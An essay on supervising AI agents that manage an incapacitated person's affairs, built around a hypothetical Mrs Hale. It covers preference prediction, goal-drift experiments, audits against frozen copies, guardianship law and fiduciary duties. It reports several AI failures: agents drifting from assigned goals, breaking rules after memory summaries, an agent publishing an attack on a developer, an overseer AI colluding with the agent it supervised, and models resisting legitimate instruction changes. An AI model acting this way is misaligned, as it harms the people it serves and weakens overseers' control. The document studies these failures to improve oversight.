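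People might agree with a system they have just trained because it explains its recommendation in terms of goals they gave it a few minutes earlier, or because they want their effort to have worked. In the nine cases where participants changed their minds, the explanation may also have shown them a consideration they had overlooked. If so, ACPAgent helped them form a preference, which is valuable but differs from predicting one. Mrs Hale could use such a tool while she is well and correct its mistakes. After her stroke she can neither correct it nor be persuaded by it, so 74.7 percent is the more relevant figure, though it comes from only fifteen people.

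### Language models as stand-ins for particular people

Researchers have run much larger tests with survey questions, using models known as digital twins, which are meant to answer as one particular person would. The best-known result is in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), by Park and colleagues. They gave language models the transcripts of two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people, and the models matched those people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The score is relative to people's own consistency, so if people repeated 80 percent of their answers, for example, a model that got 68 percent right would score 85. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports newer figures from the same project, with a score of 83 for the interviews alone and 74 for basic demographic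 facts. On economic games, which are closer to a business decision, the score was 66.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from each person's answers to over 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. An exactly right answer scored 1, and other answers lost points in proportion to the size of the error. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only the person's demographics, 0.734 for models given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The full records helped the twins tell people apart, but the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was still only about 0.20. The twins also tended to be more rational than the people they imitated, so a twin of Mrs Hale might take a $300,000 premium that she would have turned down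 out of attachment to the firm.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a model can score well while capturing little about the individual. They divide each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's departure from the average. In all four datasets they studied, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model. The models' predictions accounted for 1.8 to 10.8 percent of the variation in people's departures from the average.

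Ahn and colleagues tested whether people's answers are too erratic to predict, using a survey that asked the same people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They found that 61 percent of the variation was stable, and that most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent.

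Giving the models longer descriptions of the person helped only a little. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem, but both predate the models behind the agents on sale in late 2026. Fine-tuning on human answers made the predictions of individual differences worse. This is some evidence against Earp and colleagues' proposal, although the researchers fine-tuned the models on many people's survey answers rather than on one patient's writing.

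There is probably room for improvement, since a standard statistical model that learned from other participants' answers gained two to three times as much from the same records as the language model did. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), replacing a person's full survey history with a representation that selects the evidence for each kind of question raised exact matches from about 57 to 62 percent in one test and from 56 to 63 percent in another. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) concludes from tests with personality questionnaires that a low average error is not evidence that a model reflects the particular person.

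For now, the best way to find out what Mrs Hale would say about an offer is to ask her before she falls ill. One direct answer would probably be more useful than a simulation based on hundreds of unrelated answers.

### Past wishes and the present person

Even a system that could predict Mrs Hale's wishes perfectly would need to know whether to follow her earlier wishes or her present ones. If she is in a coma, she has no present wishes that conflict with her earlier ones. But if she has dementia, she may be cheerful, attached to her routines and indifferent to everything she used to work for.

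The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), argued that the earlier self should have authority. He discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. Dworkin imagined that, years earlier, she had signed a document giving all her property to charity if she developed the disease, so that nobody could spend it on her care. In another version, she used the document to refuse treatment for any other life-threatening illness.

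Dworkin distinguished between experiential interests, such as enjoying food or music, and critical interests, which concern what a person, on reflection, thinks makes their life good. Mrs Hale's pleasure in a sunny room is experiential, while her wish to keep twelve people in work is critical. He thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Someone with severe dementia can no longer do this, so respecting her autonomy means respecting the decisions she made when she could. Dworkin accepted there might be other good reasons to give Margo what she now wants, but thought doing so would violate her autonomy.

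Rebecca Dresser, an American law professor, replied in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995) that this gives too much power to a poorly informed decision. People who sign directives often know little about living with dementia, and a doctor may never have corrected their mistakes. Many also care less than Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape, and are content to live day to day. Dresser argued that the law should protect the person as she is now, who can still suffer and enjoy things. On this view, if the clinic's $60,000 would pay for a nurse whose company Mrs Hale enjoys, a document she no longer understands is a weak reason to withhold it.

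Dworkin assumed that people like Margo needed a grasp of their lives as a whole to have critical interests. In "Respecting the Margins of Agency" (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that they need only the capacity to value, which many people keep well into Alzheimer's disease. Valuing something is more than wanting it. A person who values her work thinks she would be making a mistake if she stopped caring about it, or her sense of her own worth depends on it. If she cannot work out how to act on that value, other people should do so for her.

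Suppose Mrs Hale can no longer read a balance sheet, but becomes upset when Ruth mentions a sale and insists that "those people depend on me." Jaworska would treat this concern as a value that Ruth should act on, even though Mrs Hale could not assess the offer. If Mrs Hale just dislikes the buyer's tie, that is a passing reaction. The distinction is hard to apply when someone has good and bad days, but it gives Ruth a reason to visit several times before deciding.

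Dworkin's argument is also weaker when the instructions are silent. Margo's imaginary document had authority because it recorded a choice she had made. A prediction that Mrs Hale would have sold, however accurate, does not record any choice of hers, so there is less reason to let it override what she seems to care about now. A model trained on her old letters makes this worse because it can represent only the person who wrote them.

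### When a guess is good enough

Ruth still has to answer the buyer. Let p be the probability that a guess about Mrs Hale's wishes is right, B the benefit of acting on a right guess, and H the harm of acting on a wrong one, with both measured against doing nothing. Acting is better than doing nothing on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, so the harm must be less than p/(1 − p) times the benefit. At 68 percent accuracy, the harm must be less than 0.68 ÷ 0.32, or about 2.1, times the benefit.

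Many small gaps in the instructions pass this test easily. Suppose the firm's regular supplier runs out of the usual paper and offers a heavier one. Accepting might save $800 in idle time if Mrs Hale would have approved, and waste $600 if she wouldn't have. The harm is 0.75 times the benefit, so the AI agent can place the order, provided someone checks for errors that build up over many such guesses.

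The offer for the firm is different. If Mrs Hale would have wanted to sell, accepting would gain her the $300,000 premium. If she would have refused, the assumed harm is $1 million, because she would lose a firm she could not rebuild and her employees might lose their jobs after a year. That harm is about 3.3 times the benefit.

| Chance that the guess is right | Source of the figure | Most harm allowed, as a multiple of the benefit | Average result of selling now |
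|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | Surrogates in the 2006 review | 2.1 | Loss of $116,000 |
| 74.7% | ACPAgent, against participants' first choices | 2.9 | Loss of $29,000 |
| 86.7% | ACPAgent, after participants saw its reasoning | 6.5 | Gain of $127,000 |

Ruth should sell only if she is at least 77 percent sure that her aunt would have agreed. The two ACPAgent figures, 75 and 87 percent, fall on either side of that threshold, so a company that advertised the higher one could persuade her to make a sale that the lower one would not justify. Neither figure measures accuracy at predicting decisions about selling a business. Average accuracy also isn't the chance of being right in a particular case, which may be much lower if the person is unusual.

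The US Supreme Court has allowed similar caution about irreversible decisions. In *Cruzan* (1990), it let Missouri require clear and convincing evidence of a patient's own wishes before her parents could have her feeding tube removed.

Waiting may be better than selling or refusing now. Suppose the buyer will hold the offer open for three months for a fee of $20,000, and the doctors give Mrs Hale a 20 percent chance of being able to decide by then. If Ruth is 68 percent sure that Mrs Hale would sell, and plans to refuse if she doesn't recover, waiting gains about $21,000 on average after the fee, while refusing now gains nothing. If Ruth is 86.7 percent sure, and plans to sell if her aunt doesn't recover, waiting gains about $133,000 on average after the fee, slightly more than selling at once. The fee is worth paying if the chance of recovery is above about 10 percent in the first case,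 or above 15 percent in the second.

If the buyer won't wait, Ruth can ask Daniel, the friend Mrs Hale named as a successor. If Ruth and Daniel each had a 68 percent chance of being right and judged independently, they would be right about 82 percent of the time when they agreed, which is enough to justify the sale. But they have probably heard the same stories about the firm, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Daniel should give his opinion before he learns hers, and before either of them sees an AI prediction.

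Asking the person Mrs Hale named also respects her choice of who should decide for her. Surrogates value this role. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the use of predictors, but a common view was that the surrogate should decide how to use them. The other five would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. Patients may care less about who decides. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 percent of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning how often surrogates are wrong.

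The AI agent can help without guessing what Mrs Hale would want. It can ask the buyer for more time, send the offer to Ruth and the lawyer the same day, and search Mrs Hale's files for anything she wrote about selling. It should show Ruth and the lawyer the passages themselves, including any that conflict, and should not write an answer in Mrs Hale's voice. The most useful file may be the record of the rehearsal she held before she signed. If one of the invented situations was an offer for the firm, the record shows Ruth how her aunt answered almost the same question.

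## Detecting drift from the principal's values

Offers for the printing firm are rare, but Mrs Hale's AI agent makes small decisions every day about invoices, paper and repairs. Each decision can be reasonable, yet together they can leave her firm in a state she would never have chosen. Drift is a growing gap between what the AI agent does and what the principal wanted or would want. When Mrs Hale was well, she could catch drift at breakfast. Now someone else has to look for it, and where they should look depends on the cause.

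### Four sources of drift

The AI agent itself can change. It may save notes about past tasks, edit its own instructions, or run on a new model after the provider retires the old one. Suppose a nurse complains about late pay, and the agent saves a note to pay care invoices without checking the hours. That solves the problem for a week, but the agent then follows the note for every invoice from every nurse.

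An agent can also drift through a series of interpretations, each based on the one before. In March, Mrs Hale's agent postpones a $900 repair to a press so that the firm covers its costs. In June it treats the March decision as a precedent and postpones a $1,500 repair. After two years nobody is maintaining the presses, although her instructions have not changed since she signed them.

If a company buys the clinic and turns away patients who can't pay, the AI agent may keep sending its regular payments for a purpose Mrs Hale never intended, even if it has information about the change. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for cases where an agent acts on an outdated fact even though the correction is in the text it is working from.

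Finally, Mrs Hale might have changed her mind if she had stayed well. She might have quarreled with the clinic's director or lost interest in printing. The agent's records would not reveal this, because the agent, the instructions and the clinic would all be unchanged.

A single drift score can hide differences that affect how the drift should be repaired. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an agent that has lost its goal from one that still has the goal but has lost track of what the goal refers to. In the first case, Mrs Hale's agent might stop paying the clinic. In the second, it might keep making the payments but send them to a different clinic with a similar name.

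### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a fictional investment firm's portfolio. The system prompt, which a model reads before anything else, told each model either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step of the simulation was one quarter of trading. The main drift score compared the share of its budget that a model put into stocks suited to its goal with the share in an undisturbed run. A score of 0 meant no drift, and 1 was the maximum.

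In one test, agents received news articles and stakeholder emails over 30 steps that argued for the opposite goal but never ordered them to switch. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more emphatic prompt, which told agents to ignore the competing goal completely, significantly reduced drift for every model.

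In a harder test, the agents were told to pursue profit for up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, but in the most difficult conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold. The other models also drifted more through inaction than through action. Anyone checking Mrs Hale's agent should therefore review its payments and also look for tasks it has stopped doing, such as repairs.

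Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one meaningless message of the same length, agents mostly drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. But when they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behavior, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, each time Mrs Hale's agent postpones a repair, it becomes more likely to do so again.

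Newer models did much better at the same task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under 30 steps of pressure, and all except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero drift. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had each newer model continue from its record. Several kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across all the tests. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, so the danger depends on the setting. It still matters for Mrs Hale, because a replacement model that reads its predecessor's files may inherit its drift.

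In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), three models each worked through 12 programming tasks with a written rule to follow and code comments containing arguments against it. GPT-5 mini, told to put speed ahead of repeated security checks, was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task. It drifted far less when the rule favored security. The models mostly drifted toward values they had probably learned in training, though one, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from protecting privacy. Mrs Hale's more unusual wishes may therefore be most at risk. For example, a model trained to be prudent with money could keep finding reasons to reduce a large gift.

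None of these experiments can show how fast Mrs Hale's agent would drift. The longest ran for 74 steps, the pressure was stronger and steadier than a printing firm's mail would exert, and the models are older than those used in the personal agents on sale in late 2026.

### Memory, summaries and edited instructions

An agent that runs for months cannot fit its whole history in its context window, so its software periodically replaces old messages with a short summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether models still follow standing rules after this happens. Seven models received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was still in the context window. After one summary, the models broke it 30 percent of the time. Violations stayed at zero when the summary kept the rule and rose to 38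 percent when it left the rule out.

The models mostly kept to rules they would probably have followed anyway, such as not revealing a customer's Social Security number. Violations rose by 6 percentage points for rules of that kind and by 50 points for arbitrary company policies, which is what Mrs Hale's instructions would look like to a model. Violations returned to zero when the software simply put the exact wording of the rule back after every summary.

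Memories can also change an agent's behavior even when its instructions stay the same. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased memories shifted how every tested model used its tools. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that a particular incident in an agent's memory could abruptly trigger bad behavior, so an agent that has passed every check for a year may still fail the next one.

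Restoring an agent's original instructions may not undo the drift. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent a cautious description of itself, replaced it with a more decisive one, and let the agent save memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. The decisiveness of the agent's answers, as scored by another model, rose from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the cautious description, the score fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The test covered only one model and five tasks, and a follow-up could not rule out that any extra text given to the model would have changed its answers. The result is still a good reason to restore an agent's memory along with its instructions.

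### Agents left running

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the software developer Scott Shambaugh recounts how an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking him after he rejected its code for a widely used programming library. The agent's anonymous operator had set it up to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent was invited to update the plain-English file that described its personality, and was asked to tell the user about any change.

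The operator admitted to "five to ten word replies with min supervision" and did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file. Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted without direction, but could not determine whether the operator or the agent had made the file combative. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*, the agent ran for six more days after the article appeared.

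Dated copies of the personality file, stored where the agent could not alter them, would have helped settle the question. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a 23-day trial of an agent built to keep such records, and argues that nobody can trust a long-lived agent whose decisions they cannot reconstruct.

The startup Andon Labs left four AI models to run internet radio stations for six months without human guidance. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, all four started with the same prompt and $20. Radio Online's *AI-Run Radio Experiment Reveals Distinct Personalities* reports that the presenters ranged from calm and polished to repetitive, conspiracy-focused and politically activist. Each station used a different model, so the results can't be used to separate drift over time from initial differences between the models. Those differences are still a warning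 for Mrs Hale, because if her provider swaps the model, the same instructions could produce a very different agent.

### The remedies in "AGI and Lock-in"

The fullest account of how to prevent drift is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which concerns institutions meant to last for millions of years. It considers what would become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that people could, with enough effort, build AI systems that reliably share an institution's goals. Mrs Hale cannot assume that about her agent, but she can use simpler versions of most of the paper's methods.

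Finnveden and colleagues begin with storing a text exactly. A computer can keep many copies and correct damaged ones by comparing them, so the chance of losing the original falls exponentially with the number of copies. But a text doesn't settle every case, so they also suggest storing an AI system that has discussed a wide range of difficult cases with the founders and can answer questions later. The record of Mrs Hale's rehearsal serves the same purpose to a lesser extent.

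Storing the original system cannot prevent drift completely, because an agent has to learn about the world to be useful, and learning may change its goals. For a hard question, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original and tell it only what it needs to know. How someone presents the facts can sway the answer, so the institution could brief several copies in different ways, ask each to comment on how to brief the others, and then have them discuss the case.

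For routine work, the institution could frequently reset its AI systems to a state it has already tested. For jobs that need a longer memory, copies with less experience could supervise the more experienced system and block anything catastrophic. The institution would also keep retesting its systems in simulated situations, including emergencies. It would examine their internal computations as far as anyone can interpret them, partly because a system might behave well in every test but badly in a situation that the testers could not simulate.

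The last method is a majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds. The paper recommends it only for drift that is effectively random. Suppose five copies of Mrs Hale's agent each have a 10 percent chance of misjudging a payment. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But suppose that in 8 percent of cases all five make the same mistake, perhaps because their training taught them to treat large charitable gifts as a sign of fraud. The majority is then wrong at least 8 percent of the time, however many copies vote. Copies of data stored on one computer have the same weakness, since a meteor that hits the computer destroys them all.

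A supervisor that shares an agent's leanings can fail in the same way. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes Claudius, an AI agent that ran a small office shop, lost money, and once claimed to be human. A later version of the project added an AI chief executive to oversee Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but The Decoder reports that the chief executive approved Claudius's requests for special deals eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents also spent nights discussing "eternal transcendence".

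| Method | The agent has changed | Interpretations have built up | The world has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact storage | Reveals edited instructions, but not the effects of new memories or a new model | No | No |
| Fresh copies | Yes, if the original model is still available | Yes, if they have not read the agent's past decisions | Only if someone tells them the new facts |
| Frequent resets | Remove notes and edits | Remove precedents | No, and they may erase what the agent had learned |
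| Retesting | Yes, in the situations tested | Yes, in the situations tested | Only if the tests include the new facts |
| Majority vote | Random changes only | Only if the voters have not learned the same precedents | No |

These methods all compare the agent's actions with wishes Mrs Hale expressed while she was well, so none of them could show that she would have changed her mind.

Finnveden and colleagues also give three grounds for suspecting that an agent has drifted rather than responded properly to new information. The agent's aims may plainly contradict the values as originally stated. A less-informed copy of the agent, given a fair summary of what the agent now wants, may be confident that this would break a rule nobody meant to relax. Or the agent's conclusions may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. For example, if Mrs Hale's agent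 would close the firm if it read the accounts before the customers' letters, but not if it read the letters first, Ruth should not rely on either answer.

### Auditing the AI agent against a frozen copy

Small monthly changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the AI agent starts by deciding every case as Mrs Hale would have wanted, and loses 1 percent of its remaining agreement with her each month. After five years, agreement would be 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55 percent. Someone who compared each month's behavior only with the previous month's would see very little change each time, so the comparison has to be with the original agent. If a yearly reset restored full agreement, agreement would never fall below about 89 percent.

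A frozen copy of the AI agent, with the model, instructions and memory it had when Mrs Hale approved it, makes that comparison possible. Every three months, whoever supervises the agent for her could pick 200 of its decisions at random, give the copy the facts behind each one, and count how often the copy decides differently. The agent should not write the briefing that gives the copy these facts, and the briefing should not include the agent's past decisions, since Menon and colleagues found that a model can inherit drift from another model's record.

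Some disagreements are normal, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose that in thousands of trials before Mrs Hale fell ill, two runs of the frozen copy disagreed 3 percent of the time, which would be 6 disagreements in an audit of 200 cases. This quarter's audit finds 16. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance, is √(200 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 2.4, so 16 is about four standard deviations above normal. If nothing had changed, 16 or more disagreements would turn up in roughly one audit in 2,500.

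That calculation is valid only if the 200 decisions are independent, and 12 payments to one supplier may be a single disagreement counted 12 times. The normal rate also has to come from many trials. If it came from one earlier batch of 200, that count could have been unusually low, and the gap between 6 and 16 would be only about two standard deviations.

Even a sound audit shows only that the agent and the frozen copy now decide differently. The closest experiment to such an audit shows why the copy may be at fault. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) let personal-assistant agents update their own instructions, memory or tools while doing ordinary tasks, then compared them with copies that had never updated. The updated agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unchanged copies failed none. But the researchers had searched for cases in which the unchanged copy behaved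 safely, so that contrast exaggerates the difference.

The updated agents failed 1,105 of the 3,435 candidate tests, or 32 percent, and the unchanged copies failed 833, or 24 percent. Only the updated agent failed in 514 tests, and only the unchanged copy failed in 242. Updating therefore made the agents less safe on average, but someone who always trusted the unchanged copy would often have been wrong. In the selected cases, the updated agents completed 47 percent of tasks, compared with 36 percent for the unchanged copies.

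The next step in Mrs Hale's audit is to find out what caused the 16 disagreements. Suppose 5 disappear once the frozen copy is told that the firm's usual paper supplier has closed. Those 5 came from a change in circumstances, and the agent was right to buy elsewhere. If 8 of the remaining 11 are postponed repairs, the agent has probably built up a bad precedent, and Ruth should ask the production manager about the presses. If a stored note seems to be the cause, the supervisor can run the agent with and without it. *DriftGuard* (2026) automates a similar comparison, measuring how a memory affects the agent's next action and the eventual result.

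The provider may withdraw the original model, which would leave no frozen copy for comparison. Mrs Hale could avoid this by choosing a model whose files she can download and keep. Otherwise, the supervisor can present the situations from the rehearsal again and compare the system's answers with Mrs Hale's own. A dozen cases are too few to detect a small change, so it would be worth recording several dozen while she is well.

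### When the AI agent is too faithful

An agent could also pass every audit for ten years and still fail Mrs Hale, because it would be carrying out the wishes she had at 71, which took no account of anything that happened later. If the clinic had started turning poor patients away, her friends might be sure she would have stopped giving, but a frozen copy that knew only her old instructions would approve every payment.

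Finnveden and colleagues list several reasons why people's values change, including physical condition, age, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Mrs Hale would probably want her agent to allow for news about the clinic, but not for pressure that a persistent nephew might have put on her. The methods for preventing drift do not separate the two, and Finnveden and colleagues warn that they can suppress changes that come from reflection and learning as well as changes that nearly everyone would want to avoid.

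An agent that resists drift can also resist a legitimate change of instructions. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. If Ruth and the lawyer amended Mrs Hale's instructions, an agent like that might keep following the old ones, so they should test it after every amendment.

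On a larger scale, the same methods make lock-in possible: someone could fix values or institutions so firmly that later people cannot change them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with AGI and unchallenged military and economic power could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Its AI systems would not age, and it could store copies of them worldwide. If an argument kept causing these systems to doubt their original goals, the institution could prevent them from encountering it, and in the extreme case could halt philosophy and technological progress.

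The paper claims that this is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. According to the paper, an institution could probably eliminate internal drift in practice, although not every source of it can be ruled out. The paper also notes that repeatedly resetting and testing AI systems might wrong them if they have moral status.

Some stability may still be good, for example to protect basic human rights or to prevent anyone from locking in worse values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all kinds of change except a few it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. If nobody owns an AI agent, there may be no one left who can make an endorsed change.

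Mrs Hale can apply the same idea to her own mandate. It already forbids the AI agent to edit her instructions, but she could change them if she recovered. Ruth and the lawyer could also change them by acting together, and so could a court. Mrs Hale could also write down why she chose the clinic, and add that if the clinic stops treating people who can't pay, the AI agent must hold the money and ask Ruth.

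## Supervising the agent in the principal's place

After Mrs Hale's stroke, the summary she used to read at breakfast goes to Ruth, who is a poor choice as its only reader. The AI agent is Ruth's tool, so its mistakes count as hers, and a bad month reflects on her. She may have to repay any loss she causes by breaching her duties, which gives her a reason to be careful but also a reason to keep quiet about problems. Someone else therefore has to watch both Ruth and the software.

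### Accounts that somebody has to request

The uniform Act, as set out in the South Dakota Legislature's bill, requires an attorney to record every receipt, payment and transaction, unless the power of attorney says otherwise. She has to disclose the record only when ordered by a court or asked by the principal, a guardian, another fiduciary acting for the principal, or a public agency that protects the principal's welfare. After a request, she has 30 days to comply or to explain in writing why she needs another 30.

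Many more people can ask a court to review what the attorney has done. They include the principal's spouse, parents and descendants, anyone who would inherit from her, her caregiver, a bank asked to accept the power, and anyone else who shows enough interest in her welfare. If the principal objects, the court must dismiss the case unless it finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the power herself.

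Mrs Hale's nurse could therefore take Ruth to court but could not demand to see the accounts. The drafters kept the accounts private because some principals would not want relatives reading their bank statements. That works while the principal can ask for the accounts herself. If a stroke leaves her unable to ask, a friend with a vague worry may have to sue to find out whether it is justified.

Virginia's version, *Uniform Power of Attorney Act; agent's duty of disclosure* (General Assembly of Virginia, 2026), closes much of this gap. Relatives, caregivers and most of the others who could go to court can inspect up to five years of records if they believe in good faith that the principal is incapacitated. A power of attorney created since July 2026 can remove that right only if the principal has signed an express statement that she understands the provision and wants it, whether or not it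 is in her best interests. Mrs Hale can go further without a statute by having her power of attorney require Ruth to send the accounts to a named reviewer every quarter.

She could also appoint her friend Daniel as a joint attorney. Under the uniform Act, each of two attorneys can act alone unless the document requires them to agree, and neither has to monitor the other. An attorney who actually knows that the other is breaching a duty must tell the principal or, if she is incapacitated, take reasonable steps to protect her. One who does nothing is liable for the losses a warning would have prevented. Because this duty depends on actual knowledge, Daniel would be safer from liability if he never looked at the books. Requiring both signatures for everything would make him look, but the nurses might go unpaid whenever he was unavailable to sign. The drafters preferred a single attorney with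 named successors, partly because joint attorneys may fight over an incapacitated principal's property.

The Act also excuses an attorney for the mistakes of a person she hires, if she chose and monitored that person carefully. Since software is not a person, Ruth should not count on this protection when the AI agent makes a mistake.

### The Office of the Public Guardian

In England and Wales, a public body called the Office of the Public Guardian keeps the register of lasting powers of attorney and investigates concerns about the people who hold them. The Court of Protection can remove an attorney, and it can appoint a deputy, the local equivalent of a guardian, for someone who never signed a power of attorney.

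The Office checks deputies routinely. They send it a report each year, pay for their supervision, and may receive visits. Guardians appointed by the High Court for missing people have a similar duty to report. According to the Office of the Public Guardian (2020), their yearly report must include bank statements, the reasons for their decisions, and what the people they consulted told them. A guardian who doesn't send one may face closer supervision or replacement. With attorneys, the Office mostly waits for somebody to raise a concern.

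The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records 13,183 concerns in the year to March 2026, up 17 percent. The Office accepted 3,645 of them for investigation and referred the rest to other services. It closed 2,982 investigations during the year. Thirteen percent of investigations led to court action, and 5 percent led to a milder step, such as asking the attorneys for revised accounts a few months later. The other 82 percent needed no further action, either because the investigation had resolved the problem or because there was no evidence of one. The published figure combines these two outcomes, so it doesn't show how many concerns were false alarms.

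Investigations took 198 working days on average, against a target of 70. Over those nine months, an AI agent with Mrs Hale's cap of $40,000 a month could spend over $360,000. The Office did assess 97 percent of safeguarding risks within two days, so it can identify an emergency long before it completes an investigation.

In one case from the annual report, a local authority suspected attorneys of neglecting a donor (the person who had signed the powers of attorney) and giving away her money. The attorneys refused to produce accounts, so the Office got the evidence from the banks. The donor was in debt and had suffered serious injuries. The court revoked both powers and appointed a professional deputy.

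In another case that looked just as bad from outside, a care home had served an eviction notice over unpaid fees, and the attorneys had not supplied financial information. The investigators found no abuse. The attorneys had been overwhelmed by deciding whether to sell the donor's house. Nobody could have told them from thieves by looking at a list of payments, which is a good argument for making Ruth and the AI agent record reasons as well as amounts.

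The register holds 10.6 million powers, so there was about one concern for every 800 of them. This ratio is not a reliable measure of how rare abuse is, because many donors still run their own affairs, some have signed two powers, and the concerns include complaints about deputies. More importantly, a concern is recorded only if somebody notices something and reports it. A woman whose only visitor is the attorney robbing her will probably never appear in the figures. The 17 percent increase doesn't show whether abuse is growing either, because the number of powers and public awareness of the Office are growing too. *Safeguarding adults, England, 2024 to 2025*, which collects figures from English councils, also counts only concerns that people raised, so it misses unreported abuse too.

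An AI agent could make abuse harder to notice. In the eviction case, an unpaid bill alerted the care home, whose action led to the investigation. If Mrs Hale's agent paid her nurses on time while losing money elsewhere, nobody outside would have reason to complain.

### Care of the king, control of the crown

When Parliament gave the queen the care of George III in 1811, it also appointed a council to watch her. Hansard's copy of the Act names eight members, including both archbishops and several senior judges. Any three members could question the king's doctors on oath. The council had to meet every three months, declare the state of the king's health, and send a copy of the declaration to the Privy Council. One of the judges was the Master of the Rolls. According to an earlier debate in Hansard, the member who proposed him wanted someone who could explain the council's proceedings to the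 Commons. Hansard also shows a minister presenting the declaration of October 5, 1811 to the Commons the following January.

Parliament also divided control of the king's money. The queen, the regent and the keeper of the privy purse (the official who managed the king's personal spending) became joint trustees of any of his private property that had no trustee. The people the queen chose to pay out part of his allowance had to account to her for each sum within a month of receiving it. Every year, they and the keeper also had to swear before a judge that none of the money had gone to members of the House of Commons.

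So nobody controlled both the king's care and his powers. The abusive attorneys in the English case seem to have controlled both the donor's care and her money, and she lost out on both.

Mrs Hale can divide the work in the same way by having Daniel visit her while Ruth handles the money. The AI agent can match a nurse's invoice to a payment, but someone in the house has to check whether the nurse came. Daniel should not also judge Ruth's accounts, because he would replace her if she lost the job. Similarly, the queen's council reported on the king's health but had no power to review how the prince governed, which remained a matter for Parliament.

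### Loyalty and the company that runs the software

The provider has the most detailed view of what the AI agent does, and some scholars would give such companies legal duties toward their users. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) use "Fiduciary AI" for a system that upholds the fiduciary duties of whoever operates it. They say the system's designer should identify the setting, the principals and their best interests, and combine those interests if there are several principals. Loyalty means that the system pursues those interests, and care means that it meets the standards of the field, as a prudent investor would.

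Benthall and Shekman describe two justifications for fiduciary duties. One is that people are vulnerable to the experts they entrust with their money or health. The other is that contracts have gaps, so a broad duty lets a court decide afterwards whether the agent behaved as the parties would have agreed. The principal normally starts that review. Mrs Hale cannot, so somebody else would have to hold the provider to account, even if it had a strict duty of loyalty.

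Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, bases the duty on how conversational systems present themselves. If a company designs one to seem like an attentive adviser, it should accept an adviser's responsibilities. A system funded by payday lenders, for example, would have to disclose that funding when a user asked about business loans. If the conflict were serious enough, it might decline to answer. Erickson responds to the objection that a tool can't be loyal by arguing that the duty can rest on the companies that design and deploy it. Erickson also rejects the objection that such a duty is impractical, on the grounds that law firms and medical practices already manage one.

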